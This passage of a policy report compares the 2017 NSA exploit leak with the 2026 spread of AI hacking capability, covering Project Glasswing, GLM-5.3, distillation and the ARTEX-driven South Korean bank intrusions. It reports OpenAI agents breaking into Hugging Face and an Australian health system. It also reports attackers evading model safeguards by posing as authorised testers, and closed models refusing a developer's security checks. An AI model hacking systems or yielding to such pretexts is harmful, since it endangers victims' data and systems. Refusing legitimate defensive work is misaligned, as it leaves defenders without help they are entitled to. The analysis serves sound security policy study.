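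By June 2026 other models besides Mythos Preview had advanced hacking capability. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Daybreak as examples. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves, had hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In September Australian officials said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health system in June. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that an OpenAI executive apologised to Australia's parliament. Because the agents in both cases belonged to OpenAI, which built them, the break-ins are evidence of what the models could do outside a laboratory, but not that the capability had spread to new people.

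### Exploits for flaws that already have patches

Mythos Preview attracted attention mainly for the zero-days it found, but the flaw that WannaCry exploited with EternalBlue was by then an N-day, meaning that it was already public and only some users had patched it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that N-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw.

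The patch gap is the time during which some devices remain unpatched. AI could make this gap more dangerous. Windows users had almost four months to install the BlueKeep patch before Metasploit released its exploit. If a model could write a similar exploit within days of a patch, an attacker would find far more machines still exposed, without having to discover the flaw herself.

An AI model therefore does not need to find a new flaw to recreate the conditions of May 2017. It needs a serious flaw in widely used software, a patch to study, and enough users who delay the update, which is outside the model's control.

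### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview to a program called Project Glasswing, rather than selling access as it does with its other models. Under the program, vetted companies responsible for important systems, along with open-source developers, could use the model to look for flaws in their own products. Cheng and colleagues name the model's skill at writing exploits as one of the main reasons for this decision.

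Anthropic also built detectors, known as probes, to monitor how people use the model. The probes are meant to catch cases where a vetted partner misuses it or an employee lends someone else access.

Anthropic argued that the abilities that make the model dangerous also make it valuable for finding and fixing flaws, and for writing software with fewer of them. The restricted release gave defenders time with the model while most attackers lacked it. How much this helped depends largely on how quickly defenders could fix flaws, since more than 99 per cent of those the model had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced them.

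Glasswing controls who can use one company's model. It does not restrict another developer that trains a model of similar ability and sells it or gives it away.

### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries issued a joint warning to business leaders. They included the cybersecurity director of the NSA, the agency whose exploits the 2017 worms had used. Their *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (NSA, 2026) predicts that the most advanced AI models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, on a timeline of months rather than years.

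CyberScoop took this to mean that advanced hacking models were months away from being publicly available, but the agencies did not say so. They wrote that AI lowers barriers for malicious actors and shortens the time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is exploited. They did not predict when any particular group would get a model like Mythos Preview, and they gave no probabilities or test results. The warning is therefore better evidence of how seriously the agencies took the problem than of how fast the capability would spread.

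The agencies recommended five steps: disconnect systems that don't need to be exposed, install patches faster, deal with software that no longer gets updates, tighten control over who can log in, and prepare for break-ins. They acknowledged that none of this was new. The first three steps would have protected most of the English hospitals that WannaCry infected.

### How the capability reaches other people

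An attacker who cannot join Project Glasswing has several other ways to get help from a capable model. They differ in how capable the model is and in whether its developer can revoke the attacker's access.

The simplest way to get such a model is to download an open-weight one, whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable computers can run a copy and retrain it to drop its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading models. That lag may still leave a large gap in hacking ability, because successes on the Firefox test rose from two to 181 between one Anthropic model and the next. For the same reason, an open-weight developer could close much of the gap with a single release.

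Attackers already use these models. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) relays a WIRED report that four groups studied by the security company CrowdStrike used open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek alongside Anthropic's Claude. An attacker can use DeepSeek's models through the company's online service, and if the service blocks her, she can run her own copy instead.

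Distillation can help weaker developers catch up. A developer collects many answers from a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate them. *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the labs reached Claude through fake accounts and networks of intermediary computers, and also collected other users' exchanges with it. But a developer can copy only the answers it can get from the stronger model. Fake accounts gave labs access to the Claude models that Anthropic sold to the public, which did not include Mythos Preview, so its restricted release also made distillation harder.

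An attacker who misuses a hosted model, one that runs on its developer's computers, gets a model closer to the best available. All four groups in the WIRED report got past the models' safeguards, often by saying that they were doing authorised security testing. Such requests are hard to refuse because real testers ask for the same help. One group worked in Chinese, one in Spanish and English, one in Indonesian and one in Russian. Their attacks between May and August 2026 hit health care organisations in Argentina and government targets in Brazil and Colombia. The group working in Spanish and English compromised at least 15 organisations.

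A developer can watch for misuse of a hosted model and close the account responsible. The four groups nevertheless kept their campaigns running by themselves for long periods. CrowdStrike could study them because they had left their servers open to anyone on the internet, so its findings may apply more to careless attackers than to careful ones.

Unauthorised access means using a model without the developer's permission, for example through a stolen login. The fake accounts in the distillation campaigns show that outsiders can do this on a large scale with public models. Restricting a model to vetted partners reduces the number of accounts, but outsiders may still gain access through a partner's staff or contractors. Baram had the same worry about contractors who handle state exploits.

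Theft of a model's weights (its parameters) comes closest to what happened to the NSA. A thief with the weights of Mythos Preview could run it without monitoring and publish it for others to use. No such theft has become public. In June 2026 CrowdStrike (2026) reported that hackers linked to China were stepping up espionage against technology companies to steal AI capabilities, and that they accounted for more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions in the sector. That figure covers technology companies in general, so it shows an effort to break into the places where weights are kept, but not how close anyone has come to stealing them.

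### The South Korean bank intrusions

The best-documented case of an individual using AI to attack on a large scale began in late September 2026. News of break-ins at South Korean financial institutions emerged on 30 September. Smalley reports that by 6 October at least seven institutions had lost the personal data of at least 68,000 people, and the police had assigned 28 investigators. Officials had traced the attacks to 33 internet addresses linked to at least 12 countries. President Lee Jae Myung said that AI had made it possible to "hack with ease even without specialized skills".

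CrowdStrike published its findings the next day in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). It had connected the attacks to a single internet address. Coker (2026) explains in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* that a server at that address was running ARTEX, a penetration testing tool, and had a folder that anyone could open. The folder contained instructions in Chinese telling an AI model how to carry out a test. The instructions led CrowdStrike to a second server, in Hong Kong, which held records of the attacker's sessions with AI tools.

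ARTEX is a harness, software that connects an AI model to other programs so that the model can act. A Chinese security engineer had released it on GitHub earlier in 2026, with a notice telling people not to use it against real online systems. In a harness of this kind, the model chooses a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next step. FuzzBunch also helped its users run attacks, but a person had to choose the steps.

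The attack combined several products:

| Product | Developer | What the attacker used it for |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEX | A Chinese security engineer | Finding vulnerabilities and breaking into particular services |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek, China | The main model behind ARTEX |
| Claude Code | Anthropic, United States | Further sessions, including questions about selling the data |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI, China | Some of the Claude Code sessions |
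| Grok 4.6 | xAI, United States | Some of the Claude Code sessions |

Claude Code is a harness, and the attacker connected other companies' models to it, so when news reports describe him asking Claude for help, it is not always clear which model answered. His use of tools from several developers also limited what any one of them could have done to stop him. If Anthropic had closed his account, he would still have had ARTEX and DeepSeek, which he used for most of the work.

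He got into one bank through a service that loan brokers use to track applications, and into another through a system that supports employees working on their phones. Shinhan Bank reported that he had taken the data of about 25,000 customers, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported a breach affecting 40,000 people. KB Kookmin Bank lost the data of 119 people. He then asked where hackers usually sell Korean data and asked for help finding Telegram groups that trade it.

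### Who the attacker was

CrowdStrike believes the attacker is probably a 26-year-old in Guangdong, in southern China. In one session on the attacker's server, the user had asked for a security researcher's résumé and supplied an age, an education and a location. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, adds that a man who answered the phone number CrowdStrike had published said he knew nothing about the matter.

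The résumé may describe the attacker, since people usually ask for their own, but the attacker could have written one for a friend or made up the details. CrowdStrike could not confirm the link (Stanciuc, 2026, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*). The company had only moderate confidence even in the broader judgement that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. It based that judgement on the Chinese prompts and the choice of ARTEX, a tool anyone could download.

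*Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the police had not settled whether they were looking for one person or an organised group. This matters to the argument from precedent because, unless one person carried out the attacks, they don't support the claim that AI lets one person do the work of many.

### How far the breaches spread

The number of victims kept growing for weeks after CrowdStrike's report. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) gives the count for mid-October. *Bithumb, Mirae Asset, Daishin join growing list of cyberattack victims* (Jun, 2026) gives the count two weeks later, and *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (The Korea Times, 2026) gives the count for early November.

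| Date in 2026 | Financial firms | Personal data exposed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | At least 7 | At least 68,000 people | Smalley |
| 9 October | At least 9 banks targeted | No total | Claims Journal |
| 14 October | 16 | About 100,000 records | Park |
| 28 October | 20 | No total | Jun |
| 5 November | 37 | More than 470,000 records | The Korea Times |

The later totals cover the whole financial sector, so they should not all be attributed to the suspect in Guangdong. Some of the later activity came from North Korean internet addresses, though officials cautioned that this did not establish who was responsible. By then, many other people had ARTEX.

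Thieves had taken about 1 billion won, or $745,000, across the 40 incidents in the November count, at least three times the ransoms paid in WannaCry and from far fewer victims. Accounts differ on how sensitive the data was. Park lists names and resident registration numbers among the exposed information in October, while the Financial Services Commission, South Korea's regulator, said in November that the records did not include names, identity numbers or account numbers that could enable illegal transactions.

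Daishin Securities noticed suspicious access to a server on 17 October, but it had to review more than 60,000 signals disguised as legitimate ones before it could confirm that it had lost the data of 38,490 customers.

The Korean authorities responded by ordering checks at 580 financial companies and promising to hold chief executives responsible for serious failures. They also considered relaxing the rules that require banks to keep their internal networks separate from the internet, so that banks could use AI for defence. The Five Eyes agencies had recommended both using AI and reducing outside connections, but the Korean proposal shows that a bank may have to do less of one to do more of the other.

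### What happened when ARTEX's author withdrew it

On 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike's report, ARTEX's developer removed the code from GitHub and said that future versions would not be public. Someone posted an English translation the same day. By 24 November, other users had copied that translation on the site more than 6,900 times.

Researchers could follow the spread because each user runs a control page that displays the same small icon. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that they found 8,427 of these pages on the internet between 1 June and 24 November. About 90 per cent appeared after the developer withdrew the code. Fewer than ten new pages a week appeared in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after the withdrawal.

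The figures overstate the number of attackers. Many of the pages belong to researchers and professional testers, and the method counts a page again if it moves to a new address. Half of the pages were reachable for eight days or less, which suggests that many people were only trying the tool. The withdrawal itself probably did not cause the increase, since CrowdStrike's report and the news from South Korea had just made ARTEX famous.

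Still, the developer could not take back what he had published, just as the NSA could not take back EternalBlue after it leaked in April 2017. Defenders also had fewer options than they did against EternalBlue. No single patch stops ARTEX, because it looks for whatever flaws a target has. It runs on the attacker's server, so defenders cannot find it on the victim's machines, and if they block the internet address it uses, the attacker can switch to another within minutes.

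### Elite skill or cheap labour

Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on hacking groups, told reporters that the South Korean case was significant because AI let one person attack many organisations in a very short time. CrowdStrike's view is that AI supplied the attacker's tools, but he got in because security was weak (Moon, 2026, *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*).

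The two statements are compatible if AI mainly supplied labour rather than rare skill. The known entry points were a broker's enquiry page and a support system for staff phones, both belonging to individual banks. No published account of the campaign describes an exploit for software on millions of machines. The regulator's review supports CrowdStrike's point about weak security. By 8 October it had found deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms examined, nearly a quarter.

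Criminals had automated their attacks long before this. The Adylkuzz gang's servers, for example, repeated one attack against machines that all had the same flaw. But the attacker got into the two Korean banks through different services, and a human tester would have had to study each one. A model can do that for every bank on a list, and can keep working even when some of them yield nothing.

CrowdStrike's research on the four earlier groups supports the same conclusion. Two groups had sophisticated harnesses and two had simple ones, but those with simple harnesses still broke into many organisations. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the main obstacle to a larger campaign is "not engineering complexity" but the attacker's budget for tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. CrowdStrike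 expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous within a year.

The Korean attacker's skill before he used AI is uncertain. If the résumé was his, he may have had some security training, which would weaken President Lee's claim that such attacks need no special skills. But he left his records on open servers and had to ask where to sell what he had stolen, which suggests inexperience. Nobody has published an estimate of how long he would have needed without AI, so how much it helped him is unknown.

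In Halstead and Righetti's terms, he looks like a lone professional who briefly did as much work as a small team. That is a serious change, because there are tens of thousands of lone professionals and many organisations with weak security. It still falls short of the change described in premise 4 of the argument from precedent, in which such people gain a capability comparable to the NSA's. Mythos Preview came much closer to that capability in April 2026, but Anthropic had restricted who could use it, and none of the attackers described here is known to have had access.

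A more experienced group achieved more with the same tool. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a Chinese-linked espionage group that used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), the group targeted more than 200 organisations. In the 11 days from 17 October, it used one of its servers to attack organisations in at least 14 countries.

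The group got deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and broke into an interior ministry in the Middle East. Only CrowdStrike has reported these findings, and no government or victim has confirmed them. If the findings are right, a state-linked group was using a tool that a single engineer had given away, the reverse of EternalBlue, which spread from a state to outsiders. The group was also careless, and its server at times exposed its target list and its AI agents' transcripts.

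## How far the spread of AI resembles a leak

Around the end of August 2026, the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model that can write complete exploits by itself. This was the closest AI had come to the Shadow Brokers' release of NSA exploits in April 2017. In both cases, anyone could download the capability and nobody could take it back. But the NSA's exploits became less useful as people installed patches, whereas a model can keep writing new exploits. Defenders can also use the model to find flaws in their own software.

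How close the resemblance is depends on whether the developer publishes the model or runs it on its own computers.

| Feature | Leak of 2017 | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people receive | Finished exploits and a program for running them | Answers from a model that may be able to write exploits | The model itself |
| What they still need | Little for a single break-in, much more for a worm | An account, money and a way past the safeguards | Powerful computers and software that lets the model act |
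| Warning for defenders | A patch one month earlier | As long as the developer holds the model back | The months that open models take to catch up |
| Effect of a patch | Ends the danger on machines that install it | Removes one flaw, after which the model can look for others | The same |
| Can anyone withdraw it? | No | Yes, by closing accounts | No |
| Use to defenders | Testing their machines for known flaws | Finding and fixing new flaws, if the developer allows it | The same, without asking permission |

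### What GLM-5.3 gave to anyone who downloaded it

According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld in April. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, but the study also cites a US government testing centre that called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

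Safeguards on a published model do little, because people who download it can remove them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) noted this about GLM-5.2, the previous version.

Some writers concluded from GLM-5.2 that restricting the best models had become pointless. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took the Five Eyes warning of June 2026 to mean that governments no longer thought they could confine AI hacking capability to benign users. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe wanted the discussion to move beyond denying attackers access to frontier models.

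Measurements suggest that restricting access still delayed the spread of AI hacking capability. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as a closed model from February 2026, and in another comparison about as well as one from November 2025. That is a lag of four to seven months. Restriction doesn't keep the capability from anyone permanently, but defenders can use the delay if they can fix vulnerabilities that quickly.

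Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks people exaggerate the danger of open weights. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, he argues that people who download a model also need the computing power and tooling to run it before they can match its real-world effectiveness. GLM-5.3, for example, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, far more than an ordinary home computer can handle. By contrast, in 2017 a beginner could start breaking into Windows machines about an hour after downloading the NSA's toolkit.

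However, attackers can rent computers, and ARTEX, the free tool used against the South Korean banks, supplies much of the tooling. The main remaining cost is computing, which fits CrowdStrike's finding that token budgets limited attackers more than engineering did. Attackers can rerun a leaked exploit for almost nothing, but they pay for every attempt with a model, including the ones that fail.

In an article of 6 October 2026 that Blanco describes, Lambert also pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. WannaCry began only 28 days after the Shadow Brokers' leak. The lack of a comparable attack is some evidence that releasing a model does not immediately lead to a worm.

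It is weaker evidence about quieter attacks. The Adylkuzz gang used EternalBlue for at least ten days before anyone noticed, even though EternalBlue was easy to recognise. An AI model runs on the attacker's computers and may leave nothing on the victim's machine to show which model wrote the code. CrowdStrike's report on the South Korean banks came out the day after Lambert's article and listed GLM-5.3 among the models the attacker had used, although DeepSeek's model had done most of the work.

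### Smeets's case that exploits are a small part of the job

Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, offers a more basic objection to treating either a leak or a model as a transfer of state power. In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, Smeets (2022) divides an effective military cyber programme into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisational structure, and considers people the most important. Besides hackers, a programme needs linguists, strategists, lawyers, administrators and analysts who understand the target.

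Smeets thinks commentators overrate zero-days. He quotes Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's hacking unit, who said that on large networks "persistence and focus will get you in" without zero-days. Testing a tool can be harder than finding a flaw, because an attacker has to know what the tool will encounter inside the target and how it should respond. Smeets gives the example of Stuxnet in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*. To test Stuxnet, the United States and Israel built a replica of part of Iran's enrichment plant, using centrifuges from Gaddafi's Libya, and needed nuclear specialists to make sure it was accurate.

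On this view, the Shadow Brokers leaked one of the five parts and some of another. Downloading the NSA's exploits did not give a criminal all of the agency's capabilities, and downloading GLM-5.3 doesn't either.

Smeets is describing programmes that must hit a chosen target, at a chosen time, within the law. A worm has far fewer requirements, so exploits can make up a much larger share of them than they do for a military command. WannaCry's developers did not select victims, study their networks or consult lawyers, and their worm still disrupted a third of England's hospital trusts. Halstead and Righetti call the leak a "natural experiment" because elite exploits suddenly became available and two destructive worms soon followed.

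Some of Smeets's own examples also suggest that the other parts can be cheap or unnecessary. He reports that the Russian group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on infrastructure to target people involved in the 2016 US election, a small fraction of what brokers charge for one elite exploit. In the interview he explains that the criminals who hacked Colonial Pipeline never reached the systems that operate it. They disrupted billing, which required no engineers, and the company itself shut down the pipeline, partly because it could no longer charge customers.

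*The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang et al., 2026) attributes the limits of past cyber operations to human capacity: how quickly analysts can develop targets, how many campaigns a team can run at once, and how fast it can replace used capabilities. EternalBlue eased none of these limits, but an AI agent may ease all of them, as the South Korean attacker's run through one bank after another suggests. If Smeets is right that people matter most, a model that does some of their work is more important than a leaked exploit.

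An AI agent cannot supply everything a state programme has, such as a copy of a rare industrial plant to test its code on or a recruited insider. Bahrami and colleagues also acknowledge that cyberattacks have had limited effects in wars between closely matched opponents. Ukraine, for example, recovered quickly from the cyberattacks that accompanied Russia's invasion in 2022.

### Which attackers and victims it affects most

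CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an essay written after Mythos Preview was announced, calls fears of AI-powered zero-days understandable but misplaced. It argues that AI mostly makes existing methods faster and cheaper, and that unskilled people often cannot spot mistakes in a model's output. It cites a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, in which a single capable operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to do far more than they could have done alone, but still directed every stage.

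This argument is partly out of date, because the essay relied on Mythos Preview being available only to selected companies, and within five months anyone could download a model of similar ability. The essay's claim about who benefits has lasted better. CSIS expects the largest gains to go to mid-tier attackers, who have enough skill to check a model's work but lack staff, and it names North Korea as one of them.

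This makes AI look more like the 2017 leak, not less, because North Korea was also the state that gained most clearly from EternalBlue.

AI's effect on victims may depend on their size. An essay in Lawfare describes an "automation gap" that favours large defenders, because AI models improve with more data and large networks produce more of it. According to the essay, AI is likely to make the least difference when states attack big, well-funded organisations. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) covers the other end of the scale, organisations that are slow to adopt new technology. The shortage of skilled attackers has given them some protection. An expert took about three weeks on average to turn a vulnerability into an exploit, and AI could remove that limit.

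The two arguments are compatible, but the 2017 NotPetya attack suggests that size alone does not protect a company. The eight companies in the main study of NotPetya's cost were all large, and several ran their global business on networks that attackers could reach through a Ukrainian accounting program. A large company benefits from its data only if it also monitors the neglected parts of its network.

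### A fixed stock and a steady supply

The number of usable exploits from the Shadow Brokers leak fell over time, whereas people can keep using an AI model to write new ones. The following illustration of this difference is this report's own and uses invented numbers.

Suppose a leak releases ten equally useful exploits, and each loses half its value every three months as people install patches. After *t* months the leak is worth 10 × (1/2)^(t/3) fresh exploits, or about 0.6 after a year.

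Now suppose a model yields one such exploit a month. Each also loses half its value every three months, so its mean life is 3 ÷ ln 2, or about 4.3 months. The stock grows until the value lost each month equals the value added. It settles at the monthly supply multiplied by the mean life, and is then worth about 4.3 new exploits.

| Months | Leak, half-life of three months | Model, half-life of three months | Model, half-life of one month |
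|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| 24 | Less than 0.1 | 4.3 | 1.4 |

The model's stock of useful exploits overtakes the leak's after about five months. If harm depends on how many useful exploits exist and for how long, the model takes nearly fourteen months to cause as much total harm as the leak. The leak is much worse at first, which is when North Korea used it.

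If defenders cut the half-life of exploits to one month, the stock of useful exploits in the model falls to about 1.4. Faster patching cannot reduce it to zero, because new exploits keep arriving. Defenders can also reduce the supply of new exploits by finding flaws before attackers do or by writing software with fewer flaws. In the model, halving the supply reduces the stock as much as halving the half-life does.

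The illustration assumes a constant supply, so its result could change if flaws become harder to find or models improve. It could also change because the illustration gives every exploit the same half-life, which is unrealistic. Smeets notes that makers of industrial control systems take 150 days on average to issue a patch, before any customer installs it.

Secrecy matters even more. Microsoft had already issued a patch by the time EternalBlue leaked, so the exploit was losing value from the first day. An exploit that a criminal makes with a model and uses sparingly keeps its full value until a defender finds the flaw. How long an exploit like this stays useful therefore depends partly on how often defenders' models find the same flaws as attackers' models.

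Different finders seem to be discovering the same software flaws more often. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports this trend and explains that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. From January 2027 the company will give software makers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw. Rediscovery makes delay more dangerous if the second finder is an attacker, though it helps if that finder reports the flaw.

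### How quickly defenders repair what AI finds

The one-month half-life is based on the assumption that defenders can quickly patch the flaws AI finds. The clearest public test of this is the open-source software that Anthropic's models have searched for flaws.

By late May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the people who maintain the software and knew of patches for 97 of them (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, the same dashboard listed 5,087 reported flaws and 629 patched ones (Anthropic, 2026). The number of flaws without a patch had tripled, even though the share with one had risen from 6 to 12 per cent.

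These figures imply a half-life well above three months. Even if all 532 patches added since May fixed flaws that Anthropic had already reported by then, nearly two-thirds of those older flaws would still have had no patch more than five months later, which gives a half-life of over eight months. Their true half-life would be longer, since some of the patches must have fixed newer flaws. Patches also have to reach users, which took years for some Windows machines after 2017.

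The calculation has weaknesses. Anthropic counts only the patches it knows about. Its total also includes 3,225 reports that went to maintainers without an outside check, and some of those reports may be wrong. Maintainers would probably also deal faster with flaws that attackers are already using, and Anthropic allows only seven days before it publishes those.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a less favourable count by the security company VulnCheck, which found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. That would be a repair rate of about 4 per cent. The dashboard's total of 629 patches is probably the better guide to repairs, because it includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to Anthropic.

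VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 of the models' findings, which is unfair to the maintainers because they had not heard about most of the findings. People have to check the findings before reporting them, and Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies this checking as the bottleneck. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and confirmed 94 per cent of them.

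To avoid the bottleneck, Anthropic now sends some findings directly to projects that ask for them. VulnCheck objects that this moves the checking to the maintainers. The developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, judged that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity.

Other people appear to be finding the same flaws as Anthropic. VulnCheck reports that entries marked as duplicates rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, and argues that when a finding is left waiting, someone else is likely to find and fix the flaw first. A rise that sharp may also reflect a change in how Anthropic keeps its records. But in June VulnCheck had noticed that maintainers seemed to have patched several flaws before Anthropic reported them. In one case another company, AISLE, had found and fixed the same flaw in OpenSSL, a program that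 protects internet connections.

Open-source projects may be an unusually hard case because many depend on volunteers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German review of VulnCheck's figures, points out that the figures omit flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The company did not need to persuade anyone else to act, and some of the issues may have been minor.

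Attackers seem to have used very few of these flaws so far. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 of the 93,450 flaws published in 2026 by early November, and has seen attackers exploit only two of the 442. It takes this as a sign that the findings are of little use to attackers, but attackers would probably also have exploited few of them if defenders had fixed the flaws first.

### A month's warning in 2017 and a head start in 2026

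Microsoft released its patch for EternalBlue 31 days before the leak. Project Glasswing gave selected defenders nearly five months, from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

In March 2017 the patch was ready and Windows users only had to install it, whereas in April 2026 developers had yet to write most of the patches. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues, but finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone writes a patch and they install it. Two months after GLM-5.3's release, Anthropic still knew of only 629 patches for the open-source flaws it had reported.

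More time therefore did not leave defenders better prepared. Some experts Halstead and Righetti surveyed had doubted that a four-month head start would be enough.

The warnings also differed. In 2017 administrators knew which patch to install but not how urgent it was. In 2026 Anthropic and the Five Eyes agencies publicly stressed the danger, but they could not name one particular flaw for everyone to fix. An administrator could install one patch in an afternoon, whereas patching everything faster takes staff and money.

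Zhipu also gave a warning, but a shorter one. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that the company would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it worked with vetted security partners to test the model and strengthen its controls. Two weeks is less than half the 2017 interval and far too short to repair much software. The delay could help Zhipu understand the risk, but people who downloaded the weights could remove any controls it had added.

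### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Unlike a leaked exploit, a model can help defenders find the next flaw and write a patch for it, though not every defender can use the best models. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a 2026 letter from a software developer, says that closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused to run security checks for the developer's team. It also says that Hugging Face had the same trouble after OpenAI's agents attacked it, and used GLM-5.2 to defend itself instead.

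The strongest argument for treating open weights differently from a leak is that the safeguards that stop attackers also stop some legitimate defenders, while both can use a published model. This argument does not establish whether defenders gain as much from the model as attackers do.

*Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI favors attackers or defenders, because both have many different goals and AI affects each goal differently. Lohn's longer paper, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, starts from nine arguments for an advantage on each side and describes 44 ways AI might change cyber conflict.

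Lohn thinks AI will probably make computer systems more secure, as long as it does not find new flaws and attack methods faster than defenders can respond. It can rewrite old code, check settings and help install updates, tasks that already overwhelm security staff. Defenders also control the systems under attack, so they can slow down suspicious connections or require a person's approval before anyone deletes or encrypts important files. An attacker's model may have to work slowly to avoid setting off alarms, while the defender can run a powerful model on large servers.

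Defenders need more reliable tools than attackers do. If a model writes a hundred exploits and 90 fail, the attacker still has ten that work, but if ten of a hundred patches crash hospital computers, they may do as much harm as an attack. Lohn therefore wants developers to reward reliability over originality. He also recommends public funding for "live patching", which updates a system without restarting it, and for software that engineers can mathematically prove is secure.

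Lohn thought attackers were most likely to gain the advantage if AI became good at discovering new vulnerabilities. AI had become good at this by April 2026, and the open-source figures show that repairs are lagging behind discovery. His condition for a defensive advantage has therefore not yet been met in open-source software, though it may have been met in companies that can fix their own code.

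Even before Mythos Preview, the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, was more inclined than CSET to see AI as an advantage for attackers. Its *Tipping the Scales* (2025) accepts that AI has traditionally helped defenders by letting them respond to attacks at scale, but warns that newer models may help attackers more. One reason it gives is that the most capable models are becoming more expensive to run. An attacker can spend that money looking for one way in, whereas a defender has to protect everything.

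If defenders cannot fix every flaw in time, they have to limit what an intruder can do with one. CSIS recommends defence in depth, which means placing several barriers between an intruder and anything valuable, so that no single flaw is enough to reach it. This worked to some extent in 2017, when the advertising company WPP, which had partly separate systems, lost $15 million to NotPetya, far less than Maersk or Merck.

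Lohn also called layered defences promising in May 2025, but had become more worried by December. CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises his later view that AI-assisted hacking could break down layered defences, because attackers can now adapt on a large scale. NotPetya could only repeat the few methods built into it, so a barrier that stopped those methods stopped the worm, whereas an AI agent can study the barrier and try something else.

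## Forecasting AI-enabled worms from the 2017 attacks

Halstead and Righetti estimate that expected damage from worms would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year if AI enabled a quarter of lone professional hackers to write elite exploits. They based this on the 2017 attacks and a small survey that ended three months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The uncertainty is large, with the 90 per cent confidence interval for each group whose estimates they used spanning a factor of ten to a hundred.

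### The scenario

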